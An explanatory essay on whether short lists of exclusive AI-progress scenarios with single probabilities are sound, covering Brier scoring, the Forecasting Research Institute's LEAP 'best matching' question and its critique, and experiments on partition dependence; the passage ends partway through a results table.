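# Are short lists of exclusive AI scenarios with single probabilities sound practice?

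## What is a scenario menu with probabilities, and what is it for?

A scenario menu is a short list of possible futures, each with a probability, and the probabilities add up to 100%. Think tanks, survey teams and companies use such lists to describe how artificial intelligence (AI) might develop. An invented menu for AI capability at the end of 2030 might give slow progress 30%, moderate progress 50% and rapid progress 20%. The 30% means that the menu's author sees 30 chances in 100 that the AI of late 2030 will fit the heading "slow". Because the probabilities add up to 100%, the author also commits to the view that exactly one heading will apply.

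Real menus look much like this one. *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), a guide for European decision-makers from the German appliedAI Institute, puts 5% on a plateau in AI capability over the next 36 months, 50% on a continued pace and 45% on an accelerated pace. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists, AI specialists, proven forecasters and members of the public divided their probability between slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, but *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) puts no probabilities on them.

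The question is whether a short list of exclusive scenarios with one percentage each gives trustworthy probabilities and useful plans, or whether forecasters would do better to express uncertainty another way.

### Classes and stories

A scenario describes one way the future could go, usually by combining several developments in a story. A menu with probabilities needs a simpler structure called a partition, which divides all possible outcomes into classes that do not overlap (exclusive) and leave nothing out (exhaustive). For the throw of a die, "odd" and "even" form a partition, but "odd" and "greater than four" do not, because a five belongs to both and a two to neither.

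In the invented menu, "slow" names a class that includes many different futures. In some, a war interrupts the supply of chips. In others, investors lose patience, or laboratories build much larger models and get little for the money. The 30% covers all of these together. Hobbs and colleagues likewise call the four items in their list "scenario classes" and describe two variants of each. Under "progress continues", for example, the variants are "Forgetful AI" and "Digital Only AI". A probability for "progress continues" would have to cover both, along with every variant they did not describe.

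A story can't be more probable than the class it belongs to. Suppose we expand "rapid", which has a probability of 20% in the invented menu, into a story in which many people leave the labour force, and we give that an even chance if progress is rapid. The story then has a probability of 0.20 × 0.50, or 10%. If we add that Congress responds with a universal basic income, and give that a one-in-five chance in such a world, the probability falls to 2%. In symbols, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and the second factor can't exceed 1. Adding a detail leaves the probability unchanged only if the detail was certain given the rest of the story.

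In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told one detailed story with two endings and presented it as one of many possible futures. They later clarified in a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work), while their median dates were somewhat later. Even the most likely year can have less than a 50% chance of being the right one.

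Readers of a menu can mistake the probability of a class for the probability of the story told about it. appliedAI Institute separates its three projections by the speed of technical progress alone, then attaches consequences to each. For the accelerated pace, these include billion-dollar companies with a single employee. The 45% is only the chance of the accelerated pace. The chance of both that pace and such companies is 45% or lower. Such companies might also appear at a slower pace, so their overall chance could be above 45%.

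A list can also fail to be exhaustive. Suppose governments agree by treaty to withdraw the most capable systems, so that the AI in use at the end of 2030 is weaker than the AI of 2026. If "slow" means small gains, no scenario on the invented menu covers this outcome. The usual fix is to add a residual category, "anything else". If an author gives it 4% and keeps the other three in proportion, they become 28.8%, 48% and 19.2%. Without the residual category, her original 30%, 50% and 20% apply only if one of the three named scenarios happens.

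Each figure on the menu is a point probability, a single number such as 20%, rather than a range such as "10% to 35%" or a full distribution over some quantity. The longer edition of appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* describes how the institute's staff reached their figures. They assessed four drivers of progress (new architectures, the autonomy of AI agents, the automation of AI research, and robotics) and combined the assessments by structured judgment, without a formula. They published single figures "for decision-making clarity" while acknowledging substantial uncertainty. They also promise a public explanation whenever a probability moves by more than five percentage points. That threshold is coarse for this menu, because the plateau scenario, the least likely at 5%, could fall to zero without triggering an explanation.

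### How to score a menu

The standard measure of a probability forecast comes from the weather service. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, worried that verification schemes tempted forecasters to play the system and to forecast something other than what they believed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score for events that can fall into exactly one of several exclusive and exhaustive classes. For each class, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event fell into that class or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The Brier score is the sum of these squares, averaged over all the forecasts if there are several. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2, so lower is better. (For yes-or-no questions some later authors count only the "yes" class, which halves every score.)

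If "moderate" comes true in the invented menu, the score is (0.30 − 0)² + (0.50 − 1)² + (0.20 − 0)² = 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.38. Someone who knew nothing and gave each class one third would have scored 0.67. The table compares these two forecasts with a third, from someone who gives "moderate" a probability of 100%.

| Forecast (slow / moderate / rapid) | Score if slow | Score if moderate | Score if rapid | Average score if the true chances are 30 / 50 / 20 |
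|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 / 50 / 20 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Equal thirds | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0 / 100 / 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The last column shows why the score discourages forecasters from misstating their beliefs. A forecaster who believes 30/50/20 expects the best score if she states exactly that. If p is what she believes and q is what she writes down, her expected score is Σ(q − p)² + 1 − Σp². She can't change 1 − Σp², and Σ(q − p)² is smallest, at zero, when q equals p. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself".

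A score means little without something to compare it with. In Brier's own example, ten forecasts of rain scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, so the actual forecasts showed skill. Long records of rainfall can supply that baseline. No such record exists for the 2030s, so the invented menu uses a probability of one third for each scenario instead, a rather arbitrary substitute.

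Brier also checked whether stated probabilities matched what happened, a property forecasters now call calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. In 85 rain forecasts, Brier found that the forecast and observed frequencies were related but did not match closely, and he concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. A person who says "30%" every morning in a town where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella today. Brier therefore thought forecasts near 0 or 1 were the most useful, provided they matched the outcomes.

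Calibration is a property of many forecasts, and the invented menu will produce one outcome. If "rapid" comes true, the menu scores 0.98 (lower is better), which is worse than equal thirds, while a rival forecast of 10/30/60 scores 0.26. If "moderate" comes true, the rival scores 0.86 and the menu 0.38. Neither result would show that the 20% was right or wrong, since things with a 20% chance happen one time in five. The arrival of "rapid" would favour the 60% over the 20% by three to one, but that isn't enough to judge a single figure. Among 64 independent events that each have a true chance of 20%, the share that occurs will typically stray about five percentage points either way, so an analyst needs roughly that many to tell a true 20% from a true 30% with much confidence. The menu's three percentages don't provide three separate tests, because once "rapid" has happened, the other two results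 follow.

### What people use menus for

A menu often just summarises what a forecaster believes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a report on a survey from April and May 2026, panel members spread their probability over the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, the statistician Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. On average, the experts put 35% on AI being at level 8 (electricity) by 2040, 24% on level 9 (agriculture) and 11% on level 10 (the rise of humans). Saying only that experts expect AI to matter about as much as electricity would leave out the 35% they put on higher levels and the 30% they put on lower ones. The format also shows how beliefs change. Among experts who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

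A common list also lets a survey team compare groups. In the Forecasting Research Institute's economic survey, economists gave moderate progress 47% on average and rapid progress 14%, a total of 61%. The totals were 62% for AI experts, 59% for the public and 55% for superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments). The four groups look close on the pace of AI, but totals and averages can hide large differences. A group that gave moderate progress 30% and rapid progress 31% would also total 61%, and an average of 14% could come from a panel in which half the members say 0% and half say 28%.

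Respondents also answered conditional questions about what would happen if a given scenario on the menu came true. The median economist forecast that, under rapid progress, 55% of US adults would be in the labour force in 2050, against 62.6% in 2025, and that the economy would grow by 3.5% a year, against 2.5% with no scenario assumed. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the full paper on this survey, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagree about the economic effects mainly because they hold different beliefs about what highly capable AI does to an economy, and less because they disagree about the pace of AI. Finding this required the conditional forecasts as well as the three scenario probabilities.

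Conditional questions do not need a probability on the scenario. An economist who thinks rapid progress has a 1% chance and one who thinks it has a 50% chance can both say what it would do to wages, as long as they share a definite idea of what "rapid" means. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, takes this approach, using a model that projects output, wages and unemployment from an assumed path of AI capability. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030, and in its extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year.

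Planners can also use a list to test a policy against several different futures and see where it fails. The five futures in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) and the five in *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), serve this purpose. Whether probabilities matter here depends on the plan. Of the 33 measures that appliedAI Institute recommends, it marks 20 as "no regret", meaning worth doing under any of its projections, so the percentages make no difference to these. It tags eight more with 95%, the combined chance of a continued or accelerated pace, and five with 45%.

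Whether to buy a measure that saves money in only one scenario can depend on that scenario's exact probability. For example, a safeguard might cost $10 million and save $40 million if progress is rapid, but nothing otherwise. It is worth buying only if the probability of rapid progress is above 25%. At the invented menu's 20%, the expected saving is $8 million, which is less than the cost, but at 30% it is $12 million. A forecasting error of a few points could therefore reverse the decision.

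A menu can serve some of these purposes well and others badly. A list that divides scenarios by the speed of AI progress gives a fair summary of a forecaster's view of that speed. It is a poor test of a hospital's plan for cyberattacks, because a 2030 with "moderate" progress could bring many attacks or few. Detailed stories that combine technology, politics and public opinion test the plan harder, but they tend to overlap, and the percentages on overlapping stories need not add up to 100.

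Using one set of probabilities for two purposes makes the problem worse. The appliedAI Institute labels several measures with 45%, its probability for an accelerated pace of AI progress, and one of them is a contingency plan for severe and rapid job losses. The chance of such job losses is a different number, and the institute assigns no probabilities to individual impacts.

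## Can AI futures be cut into a list where exactly one item comes true?

AI capability is hard to divide into exclusive classes because it advances unevenly. A system may outdo professional programmers while robots still struggle in an unfamiliar kitchen. If 2030 looks like that, "rapid" on the invented menu fits the software and "slow" fits the robots. The menu gives "rapid" 20% and "slow" 30%, but neither figure is the probability of this mixed outcome.

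Mixed futures of this kind far outnumber those in which every domain reaches the same level. The Forecasting Research Institute's economic survey describes slow, moderate and rapid scenarios covering five domains, namely research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics. Three levels in each of five domains make 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and only three of these have the same level throughout. If each domain had the invented menu's chances of 30/50/20 and the domains were independent, the probability that all five would reach the same level would be 0.30⁵ + 0.50⁵ + 0.20⁵, or 3.4%. Real domains are linked, since better chips and training methods help several at once. But even if there were a 50% chance that the domains all reached the same level together, and they were otherwise independent, mixed futures would have a 48% probability.

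An author who wants exactly one item to come true can divide futures by one measurable quantity, such as the length of the software tasks that AI completes reliably. "Under four hours", "four to forty hours" and "over forty hours" can't overlap, but a hospital would learn nothing about robots from them. Another author could keep the full stories and put every mixed future under "anything else". In the example above, that category would be the largest on the list.

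The usual fix is to ask which scenario best matches the outcome. Apart from ties, every outcome then has exactly one best match, so the list is exclusive and exhaustive. But people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about which match is best. Suppose that in 2030 AI reaches the rapid level in research and problem-solving, the moderate level in creativity and agency, and the slow level in robotics. With the levels numbered 1 to 3, someone who counts all five domains equally gets an average of 2.2 and picks "moderate". Someone who cares mainly about science looks at research and problem-solving and picks "rapid". Someone who thinks AI has reached a level only when every domain has reached it picks "slow".

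Under this wording, each story covers all the futures that match it best, but the boundaries between stories are not specified. They depend on how a judge weighs the domains and on which other stories are in the list. If the author adds a fourth story called "stagnation", some futures that used to match "slow" best will match the new story instead, so the probability of "slow" should fall even though nobody has learned anything about AI. The stories at the two ends also have no outer limit, so "slow" includes everything slower, even a complete halt, and "rapid" includes everything faster.

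### The LEAP scenario question

The Forecasting Research Institute ran into these problems with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that began in June 2025. The first results appeared on 10 November 2025 in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The panel had 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answered the same questions.

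One question described three scenarios for what AI could do at the end of 2030, whether or not anyone had adopted it. A capability counted only if it cost no more than a 2025 professional's pay for the same time. It also generally had to be at least as reliable as the people who do the task for a living.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's; few new solutions to hard problems | Automated laboratories, with human assistants, quickly improve solar cells and fusion parts | Years of research take months, weeks or days and yield bespoke cancer cures |
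| Software | About half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours | Almost all freelance jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better than AI |
| Customer service | Resolves most complaints | Can replace nearly the whole team | No human does better, nor do paralegals or bookkeepers |
| Writing | Respectable short stories; novels need heavy rewriting | Novels that need only a publisher's normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer or Booker Prize |
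| Music | A 3-minute song as good as a 2025 major-label release | A 5-minute song as good as the best of those releases | An album on the level of a Grammy winner |
| Errands and projects | Well-defined tasks of up to an hour; books a family holiday | Company projects lasting several days; rebooks the holiday when plans change | Runs a publisher or film studio as well as a very able chief executive |
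| Cars | Better, but none can drive everywhere a person can | Robotaxis go wherever a human driver can | Robotaxis are 99.9% safer than human drivers and also go off-road |
| Home robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any US home, at human speed and without help | Do more chores in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |
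| Factory robots | Repetitive, precise tasks | Switch tasks without much reprogramming | The full range of tasks, including the most dexterous |

Murphy and colleagues acknowledged that respondents might expect slow progress in some capabilities and faster progress in others, and asked them to choose the scenario that fitted best "in sum".

The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panelists, at the end of 2030, "will choose 'slow progress,' 'moderate progress,' or 'rapid progress' as best matching" how far AI had advanced. This is a more complicated question than how likely each scenario is. To settle the forecast, the institute plans to ask the panel in December 2030, "Which scenario best matches the level of AI capabilities progress to ..." If the panel no longer exists or has changed a lot, the institute will recruit a similar one, with 40% of its members from computer science, 35%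 from policy, 15% from industry and 10% from economics.

On average, experts gave 23% to "rapid" and 28% to "slow", which leaves 49% for "moderate". The institute reported averages for this question because averages of answers that total 100% also total 100%. The median answer for "rapid" was 20%, and the middle half of the experts gave it between 10% and 30%.

In their first release, Murphy and colleagues presented these figures as probabilities. They wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a world most closely mirroring "rapid" and a 28% chance that progress would plateau close to current levels. Elsewhere in the report, they referred simply to the chance people gave the rapid scenario. In a post announcing the survey, the institute gave "rapid" a 23% chance and described it by citing its prize-worthy novels and new cancer cures.

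### What did the 23% measure?

Four days after the report came out, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) criticised the question on the Effective Altruism Forum. One objection was that the institute left out the words "best matching" when it reported the results. A reader of the announcement would take 23% as the chance of prize-worthy novels and cancer cures by 2030. The respondents had considered a wider range of outcomes, including any 2030 closer to "rapid" than to "moderate". The detailed scenario is less likely than that whole range.

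Connacher Murphy, the report's lead author, accepted this point in the discussion under the post and promised to restore the qualifier. He defended the short list, arguing that a set of scenarios covering every combination would be very long and that long questionnaires make people's answers worse. The institute had chosen brevity for this question and broader coverage for others, such as the one on the Technological Richter Scale. Murphy added that he would not use the scenario question to inform his own views about extreme outcomes. That limit is sensible, but readers who see a figure for "rapid" will probably want to use it for that purpose.

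Bouchard next objected that respondents had predicted shares of votes, not probabilities. A forecast that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" doesn't mean that rapid progress has a 23% chance, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Bouchard credits titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the same forum, with fully explaining the error and persuading the institute to correct it.

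In Titotal's example, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance but thinks the panel is fallible. She puts the chance that the panel's most common choice is "rapid" at 90% if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. Her probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is therefore 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154, or 36%. The increase comes from the 0.154, the probability that progress isn't rapid but the panel chooses "rapid" anyway. An unlikely scenario gains more from false votes than it loses from missed ones because there are more worlds in which false votes can happen.

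The institute had asked for the share of votes. Suppose that 49 of a panel's 57 members would choose "rapid" in a rapid world and 13 would in any other. The expert then expects 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 ≈ 21 votes, or 37%. So an expert who believes 23% could correctly answer 23%, 36% or 37%, depending on which of three similar questions she thinks she is answering.

In general, if p is her probability of rapid progress, a is the share of panelists who choose "rapid" in a rapid world, and b is the share who choose it in any other world, she should expect a share of p × a + (1 − p) × b to choose "rapid". The same formula can be used to calculate p from her answer if a and b are known.

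| Share choosing "rapid" if it is rapid (a) | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't (b) | Expected share, for someone who believes 23% | Belief of someone who answers 23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 28% | 16% |
| 86% (49 of 57) | 23% (13 of 57) | 37% | Under 1% |

The last column matters most to anyone using the published figure. An answer of 23% could come from someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance and trusts the panel completely, or from someone who thinks rapid progress almost impossible but expects 13 people in 57 to see it anyway. The two errors can also cancel. If a is 90% and b is 3%, someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance would still expect a share of 23%. Nobody asked the respondents for their values of a and b.

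The best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. Murphy and colleagues planned to score both probabilities and point estimates by squared error, which makes the best answer the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes, the 37% above. If the institute scored by absolute error, the best answer would be the median. In the example that is 13 of 57, because the panel has a 77% chance of casting 13 votes for "rapid".

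This partly answers a puzzle that Bouchard raised. Suppose we ask volcanologists what percentage of them will say in 2050 that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. The true answer will be close to 0% or 100%, so Bouchard argued that someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should answer 100%. Under squared error, however, that answer has an expected penalty of 0.49, while an answer of 51% has an expected penalty of 0.25. A vote-share question can therefore recover a probability if respondents know the scoring rule and everyone will agree on what happened. Volcanologists will agree on whether a volcano erupted, but a panel judging a 2030 with superb software and clumsy robots probably won't agree on which scenario came true.

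Murphy's reason for using a vote was that the institute wants to reward accuracy, which requires an outcome to score against. Nobody can look up whether progress was "moderate", but the institute can count votes. He wrote that the method is unintuitive to some people but that "it allows us to incentivize this question". Being able to score answers is a real advantage, and the institute could have kept it by asking respondents for both their own probability for each scenario, which would show what they believed, and a separate forecast of the panel's vote, which it could score. Titotal proposed something close to this.

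We don't know how many people misread the question. The first release contained all three versions. Murphy and colleagues described the result as the chance of a kind of world, explained in a footnote that they had asked for the probability that panelists would choose each scenario, and printed a questionnaire that asked for the percentage who would. They had also excluded another LEAP question, about AI in schools, because respondents had read it in opposing ways. Members of the public expected less progress than experts on most questions, yet they gave the "rapid" scenario a higher figure than experts did, 26% on average. They may have thought rapid progress was more likely, or many of them may have understood the question differently.

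The institute corrected the report by 2 December 2025. It now states that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say that AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The new wording matches the question, but the correction can't fix the answers of respondents who thought they were giving a probability.

A few months later, in its economic survey of March 2026, the institute showed respondents the same three scenarios and asked directly for their own probability that the world would end up in each. The average economist gave moderate and rapid progress a combined 61%, lower than the average LEAP expert's 72% even though AI had advanced a good deal in the meantime. Most of the LEAP experts came from other fields, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording, but it is a reason not to treat the two sets of figures as one series.

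### Was the slow scenario slow?

Bouchard's remaining objection was that even the slow scenario, the lowest on the list, assumed too much progress. It had AI doing freelance programming jobs, matching a human assistant on hour-long tasks and working in kitchens, which Bouchard called "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". Bouchard thought the lowest option should have been a world in which AI stagnates or improves only modestly. Someone who expected that in 2025 had no scenario to choose. Bouchard also suspected that an ambitious lowest option raises everybody's expectations through anchoring.

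Benjamin Tereick, who disclosed that he had recommended a major grant to the institute, replied that pessimists did have an answer, because a 2030 with less progress than the slow scenario would still match that scenario best. He also thought that AI in 2025 was already close to most of the capabilities in the slow scenario, though he conceded that an option for progress behind all three scenarios might have helped. Murphy reported that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow level. Another forum user, tobycrisford, found that hard to believe and suggested defining "slow" as no significant improvement since 2025, with a separate question about what current systems could do. Murphy replied that the institute had tested versions with a section on current capabilities, but that longer questions have their own drawbacks.

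Tereick is right about the logic of "best matching", but the wording loses information. The 28% for "slow" combines people who expected AI to reach the slow level with people who expected it to stall well below it. A company deciding whether to build a data centre would want to know how many were in each group.

By December 2026, four years before the deadline, AI has surpassed parts of the slow scenario. In that scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. In spring 2026 the research organisation METR measured how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, that length was an hour and a half in April and just over three hours in May, after METR tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. AI systems now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.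 *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes moving a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. That exceeds the slow scenario and is closer to the moderate scenario's five-day jobs. A rewrite is easier in one respect, because the engineer can check the new program against the old one, which many freelance jobs don't allow.

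In the slow 2030 scenario, AI also rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, and scientific breakthroughs come almost entirely from human-run laboratories. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (a post on the mathematics blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, December 2026) reports that on 2 December Anthropic posted a paper that settles the problem. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded linear operator (a well-behaved kind of transformation) on an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself. One of Anthropic's internal models found a counterexample, and a formal version of the proof passed computer checks. A single result doesn't disprove "rarely", but AI produced several that autumn.

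The physical parts of the slow scenario have held up better. Its cars have improved but can't go everywhere a human driver can, which is still true of Waymo, the best-known robotaxi service in the United States. California barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026 after several drove into a construction closure, as Fortune reported that month in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*. No result has settled the question for household robots as results have in software and mathematics. A video of a robot loading a dishwasher wouldn't be enough, because the survey's rules require the robot to be cheap and reliable. When Bouchard checked in December 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a reliable general household robot in mid-2032. The requirements in their question are stricter than the slow scenario's, so robots that fit the scenario may arrive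 sooner than that date suggests.

Bouchard was therefore wrong to treat the whole slow scenario as wildly ambitious. In software and mathematics it was a cautious lower bound, and the panelists who thought in 2025 that AI had almost reached it were closer to the truth. Bouchard may still prove right about robots. We also can't tell from the events of 2026 whether the list was well designed in 2025, when a forecaster who expected stagnation had to choose the same option as people who expected a good deal of progress. Nor can we tell whether the list biased answers upwards. As Bouchard noted, testing for that requires at least two versions of the question.

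### How a menu ages

The same events have changed what the options mean. If AI stopped improving today, in December 2030 it would be past the slow scenario in software and mathematics, though perhaps still short of it in kitchen tasks. A panel might well vote "moderate" after four years without progress. Yet the first LEAP report described "slow" as a plateau close to the level of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute asked in a later wave about catastrophic risks under slow and rapid progress, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summed up "slow" as a world in which AI is merely a capable assistant. Those two descriptions meant nearly the same thing in mid-2025, but they no longer do.

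The scenario names add to the confusion because "slow progress" describes a speed, while the text under it describes a level. If AI reached the moderate level by 2027 and then barely improved, one panelist in 2030 could vote "moderate" based on the level and another "slow" based on the recent pace. The planned vote's wording, "progress to date", doesn't give a starting year. A fixed starting year and a checklist of capabilities would reduce this disagreement, though panelists would still have to weigh the software against the robots.

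Forecasts made with an old list of scenarios also need updating, and in 2025 they were mostly too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, the public had also underestimated it, and AI experts had done better but were still too slow. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd said his own forecasts were too slow as well. His review covers only a year and a half, and fast progress over that period doesn't guarantee rapid progress through 2030. But it is a good reason not to quote the 23% from summer 2025 as what experts believe now.

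In the LEAP wave it published in June 2026, the institute instead asked panelists when a rapid-progress scenario would arrive. This question doesn't involve the other two scenarios, so the list doesn't have to cover every possible future and panelists don't have to compare neighbouring scenarios. The question still requires a rule for deciding that the scenario has arrived. The institute's summary of the wave doesn't include the panel's answer.

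A companion question on artificial general intelligence (AGI) shows how such a rule can work. The Forecasting Research Institute counted AGI as present if a commercial system could outperform a 2025 professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Because the rule covers every such occupation, strength in coding can't make up for weakness in law, and robots don't count. The question still depends on a vote, but the event is precise, since more than 50% of LEAP panelists must agree that AGI exists. Respondents gave a probability for that event, so it was clear that their answers were chances and not shares.

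The median expert gave an 80% probability that a majority of panelists would agree on this before 2100. Assuming they would, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The institute's heading for this result gives the 2050 median but omits this assumption. An expert with these answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%. A straight line between her figures for 2050 (40%) and 2065 (60%) reaches 50% in about 2058.

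## Do the probabilities depend on how the list is cut?

The probability of rapid AI progress should be the same whether a survey lists it as one item or splits it into three. In experiments, though, people tend to give a set of outcomes a higher total probability when the list splits it into more items. Psychologists call this partition dependence, and it can distort the probabilities even when the list has no overlaps or gaps.

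### Starting from equal shares

Someone who knows nothing about N exclusive outcomes has no reason to favour any of them, and might as well give each a probability of 1/N, known as the ignorance prior. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, proposed that even people who know something start with equal probabilities for whichever classes the question lists, then move towards their own beliefs, but not far enough.

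A simple formula captures the idea:

judged probability = (1 − λ)/N + λ × belief

The number λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the person moves from an equal split toward her own beliefs. At λ = 0 she gives every item on the list the same probability, and at λ = 1 she reports exactly what she believes.

Published research supports a formula of this kind. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model a judged probability as a weighted sum of the support a person sees for the event and a prior belief that all the classes are equally likely, and they present experimental evidence for the model. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, use weights that add up to 1, as the formula here does, and include two more terms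 for the influence of a person's answers to earlier questions.

Suppose the writer of the invented menu thinks slow progress has a 30% chance, moderate 50% and rapid 20%, and that her λ is 0.7, a value chosen for illustration. On a list of three, each item starts with 0.3/3, or 10%, so she writes 10% + 0.7 × 30% = 31% for slow, 45% for moderate and 24% for rapid. A colleague then replaces "rapid" with three items: rapid in software alone, rapid in software and science, and rapid everywhere. She believes these have chances of 8%, 8% and 4%, which still total 20%. But the list now has five items, each starting with 6%, so she writes 11.6%, 11.6% and 8.8% for the three rapid ones. Her total for rapid progress has risen from 24% to 32%, although her beliefs have not changed.

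| | Her belief | "Rapid" or "not rapid" | Three items | Five items, "slow" split in three | Five items, "rapid" split in three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30% | | 31% | 39% | 27% |
| Moderate | 50% | | 45% | 41% | 41% |
| Rapid | 20% | 29% | 24% | 20% | 32% |

If a class takes up k of the N lines and she believes its probability is p, her total for it is too high by (1 − λ) × (k/N − p). The error is zero when the class's share of the lines equals its probability, which is why her total for "rapid" is correct when it is one line in five. On a short list, her probabilities therefore tend to be too high for unlikely scenarios and too low for likely ones.

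An error of this size can change a decision. The $10 million safeguard from the first section is worth buying only if rapid progress has a probability above 25%. A person whose beliefs stayed the same would reject it after filling in the three-item list but buy it after filling in the list with three kinds of rapid progress.

How much to correct a published figure depends heavily on λ. Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave rapid progress 14% on average, on a list of three scenarios. Nobody has measured λ for that survey. If it was 0.9, the formula puts their average belief at 12%, and if it was 0.7, at 6%.

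The formula also becomes implausible for very small probabilities. At λ = 0.7, nobody could put less than 10% on any item in a list of three, yet the appliedAI Institute's staff gave a plateau 5%. Either their λ was at least 0.85 or the formula fails for small probabilities. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (2025) proposes a different model, in which a person wants to report something close to her beliefs but also prefers to stay noncommittal, so her answers move towards an even spread. In one common version, each reported probability is proportional to the belief raised to a power below 1. With a power of 0.7, the invented menu comes out at 31%, 45% and 24%, the same as before to the nearest point. Splitting "rapid" in three raises its total to 30%, compared with 32% above. But this model gives 0% to an outcome she thinks impossible. The two models differ most on remote possibilities,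 so a correction is least reliable for the extreme scenarios that worry people most.

### The hottest day of the week

Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, produced the effect without showing participants a list. They asked some for the probability that "Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week" and others for the probability that "the hottest day of the week will be Sunday", which is the same event. The first wording suggests two possibilities, that Sunday will be the hottest day or that it won't, with an ignorance prior of 1/2, while the second brings seven days to mind, with a prior of 1/7 each.

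In a study with 94 people and three questions of this kind, 49% of the answers matched the lower prior (1/7 for the Sunday question) when the wording suggested it, compared with 19% when the wording suggested a two-way split. To rule out the possibility that mentioning a whole class of rivals simply makes any event seem less likely, Fox and Rottenstreich asked 42 people whether the warmest day of the week would fall on a weekday. Counting the days raises the prior for that question from 1/2 to 5/7, and the average answer rose too, from 61% to 72%.

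The effect persisted when people had relevant information. Seventy-three participants learned that a company would hire 10 of its 100 applicants, and read part of a letter that described one applicant as bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways. Their median estimate of her chance of an offer was 40% with the two-way wording and 23% with wording meant to suggest a prior of 1/10. In a final study, 144 people could take $10 or a bet that would pay $50 if General Motors rose the most of the 30 stocks in the Dow Jones index. The share who took the bet was 23% with the two-way wording and 11% with the other wording.

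These were small samples of American students. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the five studies with 603 American adults online. They published their plan in advance and gave each person either all the two-way wordings or all the wordings that suggested a longer list. They also updated some details, such as replacing General Motors with IBM.

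The table shows their average answers and, in the last column, a rough estimate of λ calculated from those averages. According to the formula, changing the starting point changes the answer by (1 − λ) times as much.

| Question | Starting points | Two-way wording | Longer-list wording | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% or 14% | 32% | 27% | 0.85 |
| Michigan wins the scoring title in a seven-team lacrosse league | 50% or 14% | 28% | 25% | 0.92 |
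| IBM rises most of 30 stocks | 50% or 3% | 20% | 18% | 0.96 |
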